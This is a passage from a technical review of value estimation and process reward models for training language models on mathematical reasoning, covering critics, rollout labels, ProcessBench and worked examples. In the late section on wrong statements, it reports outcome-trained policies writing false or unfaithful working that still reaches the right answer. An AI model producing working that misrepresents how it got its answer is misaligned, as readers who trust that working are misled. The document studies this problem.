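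A standard diagnostic, explained variance, did not reveal this. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the critic's estimates account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can probably score well on it by recognising which problems the policy usually solves. Choosing between two next steps requires much finer distinctions, because most steps in the study barely changed the chance of success.

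Near-ties must account for some of the failures, since an estimate from 256 endings still has a standard error of about 0.03 when the true value is 0.5. But small samples of fresh endings were far more reliable than the critic at identifying the best step, so the differences between steps were not all noise.

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with such samples, nine per step by default. This made each training iteration up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took, and the larger in two thirds. Because the two methods differ only in how they estimate values, this is good evidence that PPO's inaccurate critic was limiting its training.

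### Starting the critic properly

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) report a more severe failure with long reasoning. When they used standard PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems, its solutions soon became shorter and less accurate. They traced the collapse to initialising the critic from a reward model, which was common practice. The reward model had learned to score only complete responses and tended to give lower scores to less complete text.

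Those scores rose along the solution, so when PPO used them as value estimates, each token had a positive TD error. An early token's advantage includes the errors of the tokens after it, so early tokens got the largest advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that this taught the policy to favour early tokens and write less.

Their remedy has two parts. In value pretraining, they freeze the policy and train the critic on the policy's final rewards until the critic's loss levels off. They then set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic and to 0.95 or a little higher for the policy. On problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students, standard PPO scored 5.6% and the repaired version scored 41.9%. A method with no critic scored 35.8% under the same length limit.

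The policy benefited from some bootstrapping. With the critic's $\lambda$ held at 1, the AIME score was 34.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but 29.4% at 1. These scores do not support the paper's claim that the policy can use an arbitrary value function without adding bias. The derivation correctly removes the baseline, but the returns still contain the critic's later estimates. In the example of the undetected error, those estimates reverse the order of the two steps.

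A fixed $\lambda$ also treats short and long solutions differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, point out that $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so a reward a hundred tokens away hardly affects the advantage directly. They set the policy's $\lambda$ according to the solution's length $\ell$ instead:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}$$

The weights on the TD errors then add up to roughly $\alpha\ell$. With the chosen value of $\alpha = 0.05$, the advantage in a 10,000-token solution draws mainly on the next 500 tokens, compared with about 20 under a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. Most of the solution still lies outside that window, so advantages for early tokens depend heavily on the critic being right.

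The full recipe scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, a leading method without a critic. The score fell to 45 without the length adjustment, to 33 without separate settings of $\lambda$, and to 11 without value pretraining.

Both recipes train the critic with $\lambda = 1$, which makes its target the final reward, so it no longer learns by temporal differences. Only the policy's advantages still use bootstrapping. Shan and colleagues also train their critics on full returns. The name "temporal-difference critic" therefore fits the way many current systems use the critic better than the way they train it.

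### Dropping the critic, and bringing it back

Many developers had already stopped using critics. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, works much like REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group of solutions to a problem from each solution's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

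Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that most open-source projects abandoned critics after R1, citing critics' memory use and unreliable value estimates, and the simpler code possible without them. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed by a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 gigabytes, including its optimiser.

Tasks in which a model acts over many turns have revived interest in critics. Some attempts take far longer than others, so training on a group of attempts means waiting for the slowest one, and the policy may have changed by then. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one attempt per task, with a critic as the baseline. The critic is updated twice for every policy update, because with one update it could not keep up with the policy.

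On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their method solved 29.8% of tasks, compared with 27.0% for a stabilised version of GRPO. They also used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. However, training with one attempt per task does not require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline and reports stable training for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

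Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed policy's results, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate. They argue that some value functions need more sequential computation than a network can do in a single pass. They therefore built a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight candidate next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% by chance.

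Better forecasts modestly improved training results. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each iteration with the generative critic used about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO. *Start Classifying* (2026) instead changes the critic's output, training it to classify returns into categories rather than predict a single number.

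More than 1,200 training runs by Wei and colleagues help to explain why the comparisons disagree. They measured how closely an estimated policy gradient points in the true direction, using the cosine of the angle between the two. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the cosine for the average estimate, with the noise removed. For an unbiased method $c$ is 1. A critic can reduce $\nu$, which helps most when batches are small, but bootstrapping from a wrong critic lowers $c$. As $B$ grows the expression approaches $c$ and cannot exceed it, so a larger batch does not cure the bias. Measurements on simulated control tasks fitted this formula closely. Wei and colleagues did not measure these quantities in language models.

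Their language-model results followed the same pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and above. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with fewer attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. On these tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, though each setting had only one training run. The critics also received information that the policy did not, such as a reference solution or the tests used for grading, so a critic without it might help less.

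### Turning a reward model into a forecaster

A reward model can also learn to forecast without a separate critic. Reward models trained on human preferences normally learn from pairs of complete responses, using the score at the final token, so scores at earlier tokens have no training target and are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which trains every intermediate score to predict the final one.

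TCRM adds two terms to the usual preference loss. Let $m_k$ be the model's score after token $k$ and $m_K$ its score for the complete response. The terms are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(m_k - \text{sg}[m_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(m_{k-1} - \text{sg}[m_k]\big)^2$$

where $\text{sg}$ tells the training algorithm to treat the bracketed score as fixed. The lookahead term is a Monte Carlo value loss, because it pulls every score towards the final result. The smoothness term is a TD(0) loss, because it pulls each score towards the next one.

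Nikulkov proves that the ideal solution in both cases is the expected final score given the text so far, provided the smoothness term is minimised backwards from the end. The expectation is over continuations like those in the training data, and the final score is a model's estimate of human preference. Nikulkov notes that the result measures the expected outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the partial response.

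The main test is middle-token accuracy, which measures how often the model identifies the preferred response in a pair from only the first half of each. For a 32-billion-parameter model, TCRM raised it from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5%. The gain was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 52.3% to 57.6%.

In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, using the weights from the main experiments, the smoothness term alone gave 61.1%, the lookahead (Monte Carlo) term alone gave 77.9%, and both together gave 84.7%. The Monte Carlo term contributed more, as expected from how slowly value spread backward in the four-step chain. The intermediate scores were still only approximate expectations, because their remaining errors correlated with the scores.

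A model that forecasts its own final score can also act as a critic. In PPO training, using one frozen TCRM model as both reward model and critic cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, and a separate reward model gave the results similar scores. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline and its errors cannot bias the gradient. They therefore show that the frozen forecasts were adequate for reducing noise, but they don't test whether bootstrapping from them would be safe.

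Nikulkov also tested whether the forecasts could locate mistakes, using ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The test used an 8-billion-parameter TCRM model trained on mathematical solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. The model flagged a step when the score dropped far enough. Its average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, was 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels.

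Model size explains little of that gap, since a 7-billion-parameter model from the same step-labelled family scored 73.5. But that family started from a different base model specialised in mathematics, so the step labels may not account for the whole difference. Four other models that Nikulkov lists as step-labelled, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 26.6 and 42.1, below TCRM.

A falling forecast is also an indirect sign of a mistake. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as the following numbers came out right. But some mistakes raise an accurate forecast. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, so no threshold for a drop in the score would flag it.

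## Labels made by finishing the solution many times

A Monte Carlo label, also called a rollout label, comes from stopping a solution after a given step and sampling new endings from there. A critic instead learns its forecasts from solutions that the policy has already finished.

### Cutting, finishing and counting

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the standard procedure in *Math-Shepherd*. They took problems with known answers from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had two models each write 15 solutions to every problem. They cut off each solution after each step in turn. From each cut, a model called the completer wrote eight endings, and a program compared the final answers with the reference. This produced step labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions.

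Let $N$ be the number of endings from one cut, and let $R_j$ be 1 if ending $j$ has the right answer and 0 if not. The soft label is the share of successes, and the hard label is 1 if there was any success at all:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \max_j R_j$$

Wang and colleagues trained their model on hard labels mainly for convenience. They could represent the two labels with two special tokens and leave the model itself unchanged.

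Sampling eight endings after every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this with OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. Suppose a 16-step solution has a wrong answer. The algorithm cuts it after step 8 and samples eight endings. If any of them is right, it accepts the first eight steps and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. Locating the error takes four cuts and 32 endings, whereas cutting after each of the first 15 steps would take 120 endings.

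OmegaPRM also stores the endings in a tree so that it can search a failed one next. It favours failures that began from a prefix with a high success rate, because the policy should have been able to avoid them. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by labelling every step.

The search assumes that the completer can succeed from any point before the first error and from no point after it. That assumption fails when a solution simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s, which is invalid but gives the correct value, 1/4. If the solution then miscopies 1/4 as 1/5, some completions from 1/4 will still be right, so the search labels the cancelling as correct and places the first error at the miscopied line.

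### What the two labels estimate

Write $\mu$ for the completer, treated as a policy. Each ending is an independent sample of the final reward after step $a$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_{\text{soft}}] = Q^{\mu}(s, a)$$

The soft label is therefore a Monte Carlo estimate of the action value, with no bootstrapping. It is unbiased for the completer but may be far off for any other policy. When Wang and colleagues removed the test questions from a completer's training data, it became worse at finishing solutions from the same steps, and its labels were much further from human ones.

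The standard error of a soft label is $\sqrt{Q(1-Q)/N}$, which is about 0.18 with $N = 8$ endings and a true success rate of $Q = 0.5$. An advantage is estimated by the difference between the labels of two neighbouring steps, which then has a standard error of 0.25. Most steps change the chance of success by less than that, so one pair of labels is weak evidence about whether a step helped. A model trained on many soft labels can average out much of this noise.

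Averaging does not turn a hard label into an estimate of $Q$. The chance that a step gets a positive hard label is

$$P(\hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1 - Q)^N$$

| True success rate, $Q$ | 4 endings | 8 endings | 64 endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

If a step's true success rate is 0.1, all eight endings fail 43% of the time, so a valid step on a hard problem often gets a negative label. Sampling more endings makes this error rarer but gives a wrong step more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four endings and less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as endings were added.

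With enough endings, the hard label shows whether the completer can still reach the right answer. Uesato's raters applied a similar test, but they marked a step wrong if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. A completer can undo the step and go on to reach the right answer, so the step still gets a positive label.

In the fraction problem, when the toy policy completes the solutions, the soft labels are close to 0.9 for dividing by 16, 1.0 for cancelling the 6s and 0.5 for dividing by 4. The hard label is almost always 1 for all three. Using hard labels therefore removes the penalty on dividing by 4, which is valid, but also marks the invalid step of cancelling the 6s as correct.

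### Wrong steps that pass and right steps that fail

A false positive is a wrong step with a positive label. It can occur because the completer corrects the mistake, or because the mistake happens to lead to the right answer. A false negative is a valid step that gets a negative label because the completer makes a mistake later.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. A general-purpose completer with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, less than one specialized for mathematics with 1.5 billion. Generating more endings did not close the gap with human labels either. A stronger completer fails less often after a valid step, but it probably also recovers from more wrong steps.

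Much of the difference between these figures and Math-Shepherd's 86% is probably because the problems in PRM800K are much harder than those in GSM8K. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark solutions to problems at four levels of difficulty. Among solutions with a right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. When about half of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, a right answer is poor evidence that any particular step is valid.

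Zheng and colleagues also object that rollout labels depend heavily on the model that writes the solutions, so a scorer trained on them may misjudge steps written by other models.

### The Qwen comparison

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The task is to name the first wrong step or to report that there is none. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics had to agree on each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed. If $e$ is a scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error and $c$ its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is

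$$F_1 = \frac{2ec}{e + c}$$

A scorer that passes everything has $e = 0$, so it scores 0. The overall score is the average over the four sets of problems.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team used this test to compare sources of step labels. They also measured how often each trained model picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
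|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts, their own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The AI judge and the team's own rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap on ProcessBench between the models trained on them comes from the labels. The human labels, from PRM800K, cover different solutions, which may account for part of their lead. But PRM800K contains only MATH problems, and the model trained on it still did best on the harder olympiad sets. Rollout labels beat human labels on the easier GSM8K problems, 74.0 to 68.2, but trailed on Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 44.3.

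On OlympiadBench, the model trained on the team's rollouts located 12.7% of the errors and passed only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on human labels passed 87.3%. A model that predicts success would reject sound solutions like this, because every partial solution to a problem that the policy seldom solves has a low value. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which also come from rollouts, passed 93.8% of the sound solutions and found 7.4% of the errors.

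The order reverses in best-of-8 selection because only the final answer counts. A scorer gets no credit for rejecting a right answer with flawed working, and it loses a point if it then picks a tidy solution with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. The model trained on PRM800K located the error in 38.2% of them on average, and the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels in 3.8%. Four public process reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were ranking solutions largely by their answers.

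The reversal is much smaller than the gap on ProcessBench. All four models did worse than simple majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Without one benchmark, Minerva Math, the one-point difference between rollouts and human labels falls to under 0.4 points.

The best-of-8 figures use the product of the step scores, which puts the rollout labels at a disadvantage. For the solution that divides 16 and 64 by 4 and then by 4 again, an accurate forecast is 0.5 after the first step and 1.0 after the second. The last score is 1.0, but the product is only 0.5 because it still penalises the solution for a risk that was gone after the second step. With correctness labels for individual steps, however, the last score may cover only the final line and so miss an earlier mistake that the product would count.

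### Filtering and repairing the labels

Zhang and colleagues improved their rollout labels by checking them against the AI judge. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on those solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

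They then filtered a larger set from 3 million samples to 1.5 million and trained the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models on the result. These models, which scored 73.5 and 78.3 in the comparison with TCRM, were therefore trained on step labels that came from rollouts and a judge, with no human marking.

The team also varied the share of endings that had to succeed for a step to get a positive label. Raising it from 1/8 towards 7/8 made the trained model worse on both tests. The best rule was to fail a step only if all eight endings failed. A strict threshold can fail a valid step because the rest of the problem is hard. If seven of eight endings must succeed, a valid step whose endings succeed half the time passes only 3.5% of the time, while the invalid step of cancelling the 6s still passes.

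Studies disagree on whether hard or soft labels are better. Luo and colleagues, who had dropped questions that were too easy or too hard for their model, found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps and hard labels 63.3%. Wang and colleagues found little difference in choosing among solutions. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before consensus filtering, but a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label below 1 on a valid step blurs the distinction. This argument is stronger after filtering, because the judge has already marked the step correct and the step's success rate mostly reflects how hard the rest of the problem is.

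Labels that track step correctness more closely may make a scorer less useful for search. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) used Qwen's process reward model to guide a tree search on 23 problems. The search took more computation than choosing among complete solutions and was not significantly better. The scores approximated state values poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution. This case study is small, but there is no particular reason to expect a model trained to recognise valid steps to predict success.

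Xie and colleagues tackle false positives more directly. A language model checks whether each successful ending reached the answer by explicitly correcting the step under test. If so, the ending counts as a failure for that step. This restores the condition in Uesato's rule that the solver must not undo the step. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter completer and a judge of the same size, label accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. A model trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. The check misses mistakes that happen to give the right answer, such as the cancelled 6s, because the ending can reach that answer without correcting them.

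Their second stage mainly targets false negatives. They train a model on the corrected labels and compare its scores with those labels. When a score and a label differ by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the score. They repeat this over several rounds, which raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4. The relabelling adds no outside evidence, so it depends on most of the labels being right at the start. Otherwise the model would overwrite good labels with its own mistakes.

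### One ending for the whole solution

The forecast that takes the least compute needs no extra completions. The trainer checks the final answer of a complete solution and copies the result to every step. Uesato's outcome reward model learned from labels of this kind. The average label across all solutions that share a prefix is the fraction that end correctly, which is the value of the prefix. Each label is in effect a soft label with $N = 1$, where the solver itself completes the prefix.

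A label based on a single ending is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true success rate is 0.5. But sampling eight endings after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution takes as much text as 36 complete solutions, and it labels only nine steps. The 36 solutions would supply 360 steps, each labelled with the result of its own solution.

A model trained to forecast outcomes can still learn to recognise valid steps. Uesato and colleagues compared their outcome model's predictions with human step labels on 162 solutions. Averaged over all steps, the predictions agreed with the human labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels, the type used in its training, 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally and compare it with the solution's answer.

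The figure may also be lower because no forecaster can know that a sound opening will lead to a mistake six lines later. Even a perfect forecaster would often disagree with the outcome labels on early steps. However, Uesato and colleagues report similar results for the last step alone, where no later mistake is possible. Using the outcome model to choose among solutions also cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error counts only solutions with the right answer, so the model must have been responding to something in the working.

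They warn against generalising from this result, which may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. That condition holds in GSM8K, the source of their problems, but the ProcessBench figures show that it is much less true of olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues applied a 72-billion-parameter outcome model to every prefix in ProcessBench. It scored 38.9, better than several public models trained on rollout labels but far below the model trained on human labels.

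Copied labels can work better if training allows for their errors. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' *FreePRM* (2025), the model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for steps it can't classify. Probability in the buffer counts toward either label, so the model isn't forced to mark a sound opening wrong just because the solution later failed. The algorithm counts the buffer only some of the time, at random, to keep the model from putting everything there. It allows no buffer on the last step and gives that step extra weight, because the outcome is a better guide to whether that step is right.

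With a fifth of the training data, the method scored 28.5 on ProcessBench without the random switch or the extra weight, 34.3 with the switch alone, and 49.1 with both. With all the data, it scored 53.0, compared with 28.9 for the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Scores at intermediate amounts of data were lower, between 41.7 and 46.4, so the training is not very stable. Still, Sun and colleagues trained a better error-finder by checking one answer per solution than others did by finishing the solution eight times from each step.

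### Combining a judgement with a forecast

Since correctness labels and rollout labels help with different tasks, some researchers train one model on both. BiRM, the model in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, has two output layers on a shared network. One learns step correctness from an AI judge's labels, and the other learns the chance of success from rollouts or copied outcomes. The score for a partial solution is

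$$f(s) = g(s) + w\,h(s)$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores so far, $h$ is the forecast and $w$ is a weight. The idea comes from A\*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the route so far to an estimate of the cost remaining. In A\* both terms are costs in the same units. Here they are scores for different events, so the sum is useful for ranking but is not itself a probability.

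In an error-detection test, a correctness model did better on early steps and a value model did better on later ones, while BiRM beat both throughout. An early mistake leaves the policy more room to recover, so it may lower the value model's forecast less. When choosing among 128 to 512 solutions with a 7-billion-parameter base model, BiRM averaged 68.3% across three benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the correctness model and 64.7% for an outcome model. In beam search on MATH problems, it led them by 3.8 and 5.0 points.

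Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, connect the two kinds of label through a model of how errors arise and disappear. For each step $t$, their network estimates a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an invalid one. The probability $g_t$ that the solution is valid after step $t$ is then

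$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - g_{t-1})\beta_t$$

If $g$ is 0.95 and the next step has a break probability of 0.9 and no chance of repair, $g$ falls to about 0.10. If the following step has a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of a break, $g$ rises back to 0.91. Human labels train $g_t$ at individual steps. The outcome label is applied directly only to the final value and affects earlier steps through the chain of equations.

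| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Choosing among solutions | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 58.3 | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| Outcome only | 56.2 | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4% | 72.2% |

Outcome labels helped more with search, and human labels helped slightly more with finding errors. The outcome-only model came surprisingly close on ProcessBench, but an AI judge had already removed training solutions whose answer and working might not match. Without that screening, the model would learn from solutions with right answers that cancelling the 6s is harmless, or that a later step repairs the error.

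### ProcessBench scores by source of labels

| Scorer | Source of step labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None, prompted as a judge | 87.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72 billion parameters | Rollouts and AI judge in agreement | 78.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion | Rollouts and AI judge in agreement | 73.5 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4 billion | Human labels and outcomes | 65.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | Corrected rollouts | 57.4 |
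| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion | Copied outcomes | 53.0 |

The Qwen models from January 2025 still score highest among the trained scorers in this table, although Gan and colleagues used a smaller network and only a fifth of PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, beat them all with only a prompt, scoring 87.9. Much stronger models now exist, so that score should be read as a minimum for what a prompted judge can do. A prompted judge reasons at length before naming the wrong step, while the trained scorers mark each step without writing anything, so some of its advantage probably comes from the extra computation.

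## Steps on which the signals disagree

A scorer that finds errors well can still be a poor guide to the next step. The signals differ most visibly when a policy can choose among several steps.

Suppose a policy must find the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The right answer is 84. The policy opens in one of five ways:

- Height: "Split the side of 14 into 5 and 9. Then 13² − 5² = 15² − 9² = 144, so the height is 12."
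- Restatement: "We need the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15."
- Slip: "Half the perimeter is 22." It is 21. The standard formula then gives an ugly square root, which often sends the policy back to correct the mistake.
- Coordinates: "Put two corners at (0, 0) and (14, 0). The third satisfies x² + y² = 169 and (x − 14)² + y² = 225." This is valid, but the policy nearly always gets lost in the algebra.
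- Guess: "The height on the side of 14 is probably 12." This is true, but the policy gives no reason for it.

With the invented numbers below, the value of the bare problem is 0.40.

| Step | Probability | $Q$ | Human label | Advantage | Chance of a positive hard label, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.2 | 0.70 | Positive | +0.30 | over 99.9% |
| Restatement | 0.3 | 0.40 | Neutral | 0 | 98% |
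| Slip | 0.2 | 0.30 | Negative | −0.10 | 94% |
| Coordinates | 0.2 | 0.05 | Positive | −0.35 | 34% |
| Guess | 0.1 | 0.70 | Negative | +0.30 | over 99.9% |

A soft rollout label estimates the $Q$ column, and an exact critic's TD error on each step equals that step's advantage. The human labels follow the PRM800K instructions. The coordinates step gets a positive label because a sensible person might try it, and the guess gets a negative one because a rater can't quickly verify it. Uesato's raters would probably have accepted the guess, since it is true and the solver never has to undo it.

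The step that derives the height and the step that guesses it have the same $Q$ because both leave the policy with a height of 12 and the same multiplication to do.

### Which steps each signal encourages

Setlur and colleagues analyse an idealised training update that multiplies each step's probability by an exponential of its score $f(a)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta f(a)}$$

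When $\eta$ is small, a step becomes more likely if its score is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. The next table gives the step's score minus that average for each signal, counting a passing human label as 1 and a failing one as 0.

| Step | Human label, neutral passes | Human label, neutral fails | Advantage | Hard label, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
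| Restatement | +0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.13 |
| Slip | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Coordinates | +0.30 | +0.60 | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| Guess | −0.70 | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.15 |

The signals agree only on the height step, which they all encourage. The hard label does worst by the rater's standard. It encourages both steps that the rater fails, and the only step it discourages is a valid one.

If training continued until only the top-scoring steps remained, a policy trained on the human labels would choose height and coordinates equally often, because restating only delays the choice. Its success rate would be $(0.70 + 0.05)/2 = 0.375$, lower than before training. A policy trained on the advantages would choose height and the guess in their original ratio of two to one. It would succeed 70% of the time, but a third of its solutions would rest on a guess. Both results assume that the policy gets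 no better at completing the solutions it starts.

### When the policy learns the hard method

Suppose the policy learns to solve pairs of equations like these, and its success rate after the coordinates step rises from 0.05 to 0.75. The value of the bare problem then rises to 0.60, and the restatement's $Q$ rises with it because restating leads back to the same five choices.

| Step | Human label, before and after | $Q$, before → after | Advantage, before → after | Positive hard label, before → after |
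|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Positive | 0.70 → 0.70 | +0.30 → +0.10 | over 99.9% both times |
| Restatement | Neutral | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0 → 0 | 98% → 99.9% |
| Slip | Negative | 0.30 → 0.30 | −0.10 → −0.30 | 94% both times |
| Coordinates | Positive | 0.05 → 0.75 | −0.35 → +0.15 | 34% → over 99.9% |
| Guess | Negative | 0.70 → 0.70 | +0.30 → +0.10 | over 99.9% both times |

The coordinates step's advantage has gone from the worst to the best, while its human label has stayed positive. The advantages of the height, slip and guess steps have also changed, although the policy behaves the same after each of them as it did before. Rollout labels collected before the change would now be badly wrong about the coordinates step.

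Choosing height and coordinates equally often now has the higher success rate, at 72.5% compared with 70% from following the old advantages. Those advantages accurately reflected what the policy could do at the time, but following them would have led it away from the method that later became its best.

### Wrong statements and a right answer

Uesato and colleagues give a real solution of this sort, which they chose as a bad example. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. A policy trained only on final answers correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and gets the correct answer, 12.

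The rater fails this solution because both statements are false or meaningless and would confuse a child learning from them. Uesato and colleagues give teaching as a case where the steps matter as well as the answer. In the predictor's favour, the policy multiplied the right numbers for the right reason and only the wording was wrong, so penalising the sentence would not improve the arithmetic.

That defence is weaker for another of their examples. A boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet that Julia rows, and she has 80 feet to go. The policy's working multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 1.6 litres, but the correct final answer, 16, appears underneath. The policy must have reached 16 in some way that the working doesn't show, and a reader who trusted the working would get the wrong answer.

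The Julia solution is one of five that Uesato and colleagues picked at random from those with a right answer and a step marked wrong. Two of the others give the rater's judgment little support. One is the solution that the rater failed because of a blank line. In the other, the rater marked wrong a true statement, that 60 cookies at \$0.10 each cost \$6. Five solutions are too few to estimate how often raters make such mistakes, but some of the disagreement between raters and answer checks clearly comes from them.

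### Trying a guess and checking it

In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, the solver must find the odd number $t$ between 0 and 23 for which $t(t+2)$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 23. Their GPT-4 solver got this right 5.8% of the time. In one successful solution, it reduces the problem to finding a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2. It first tries 3, which fails because 9 leaves a remainder of 9, then 5, which works because 25 is 2 more than 23. It then uses this to reach $t = 17$.

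Lightman and colleagues' process reward model accepted every step. They note that solvers often falsely claim at this point that a guess works, so a scorer has to check the arithmetic of each guess.

A rater can reasonably treat the two trials alike, because 3 was as sensible a candidate as 5 before the squaring, and both lines are true. An accurate forecast would rise sharply at 5 and barely change at 3, so the advantage rewards luck. Averaged over many problems, though, the advantages show whether trying small numbers works for this policy. The forecast also falls as failed trials accumulate, which discourages further trials, whereas a rater who checks only whether each line is true would approve the fiftieth failed trial as well as the first.

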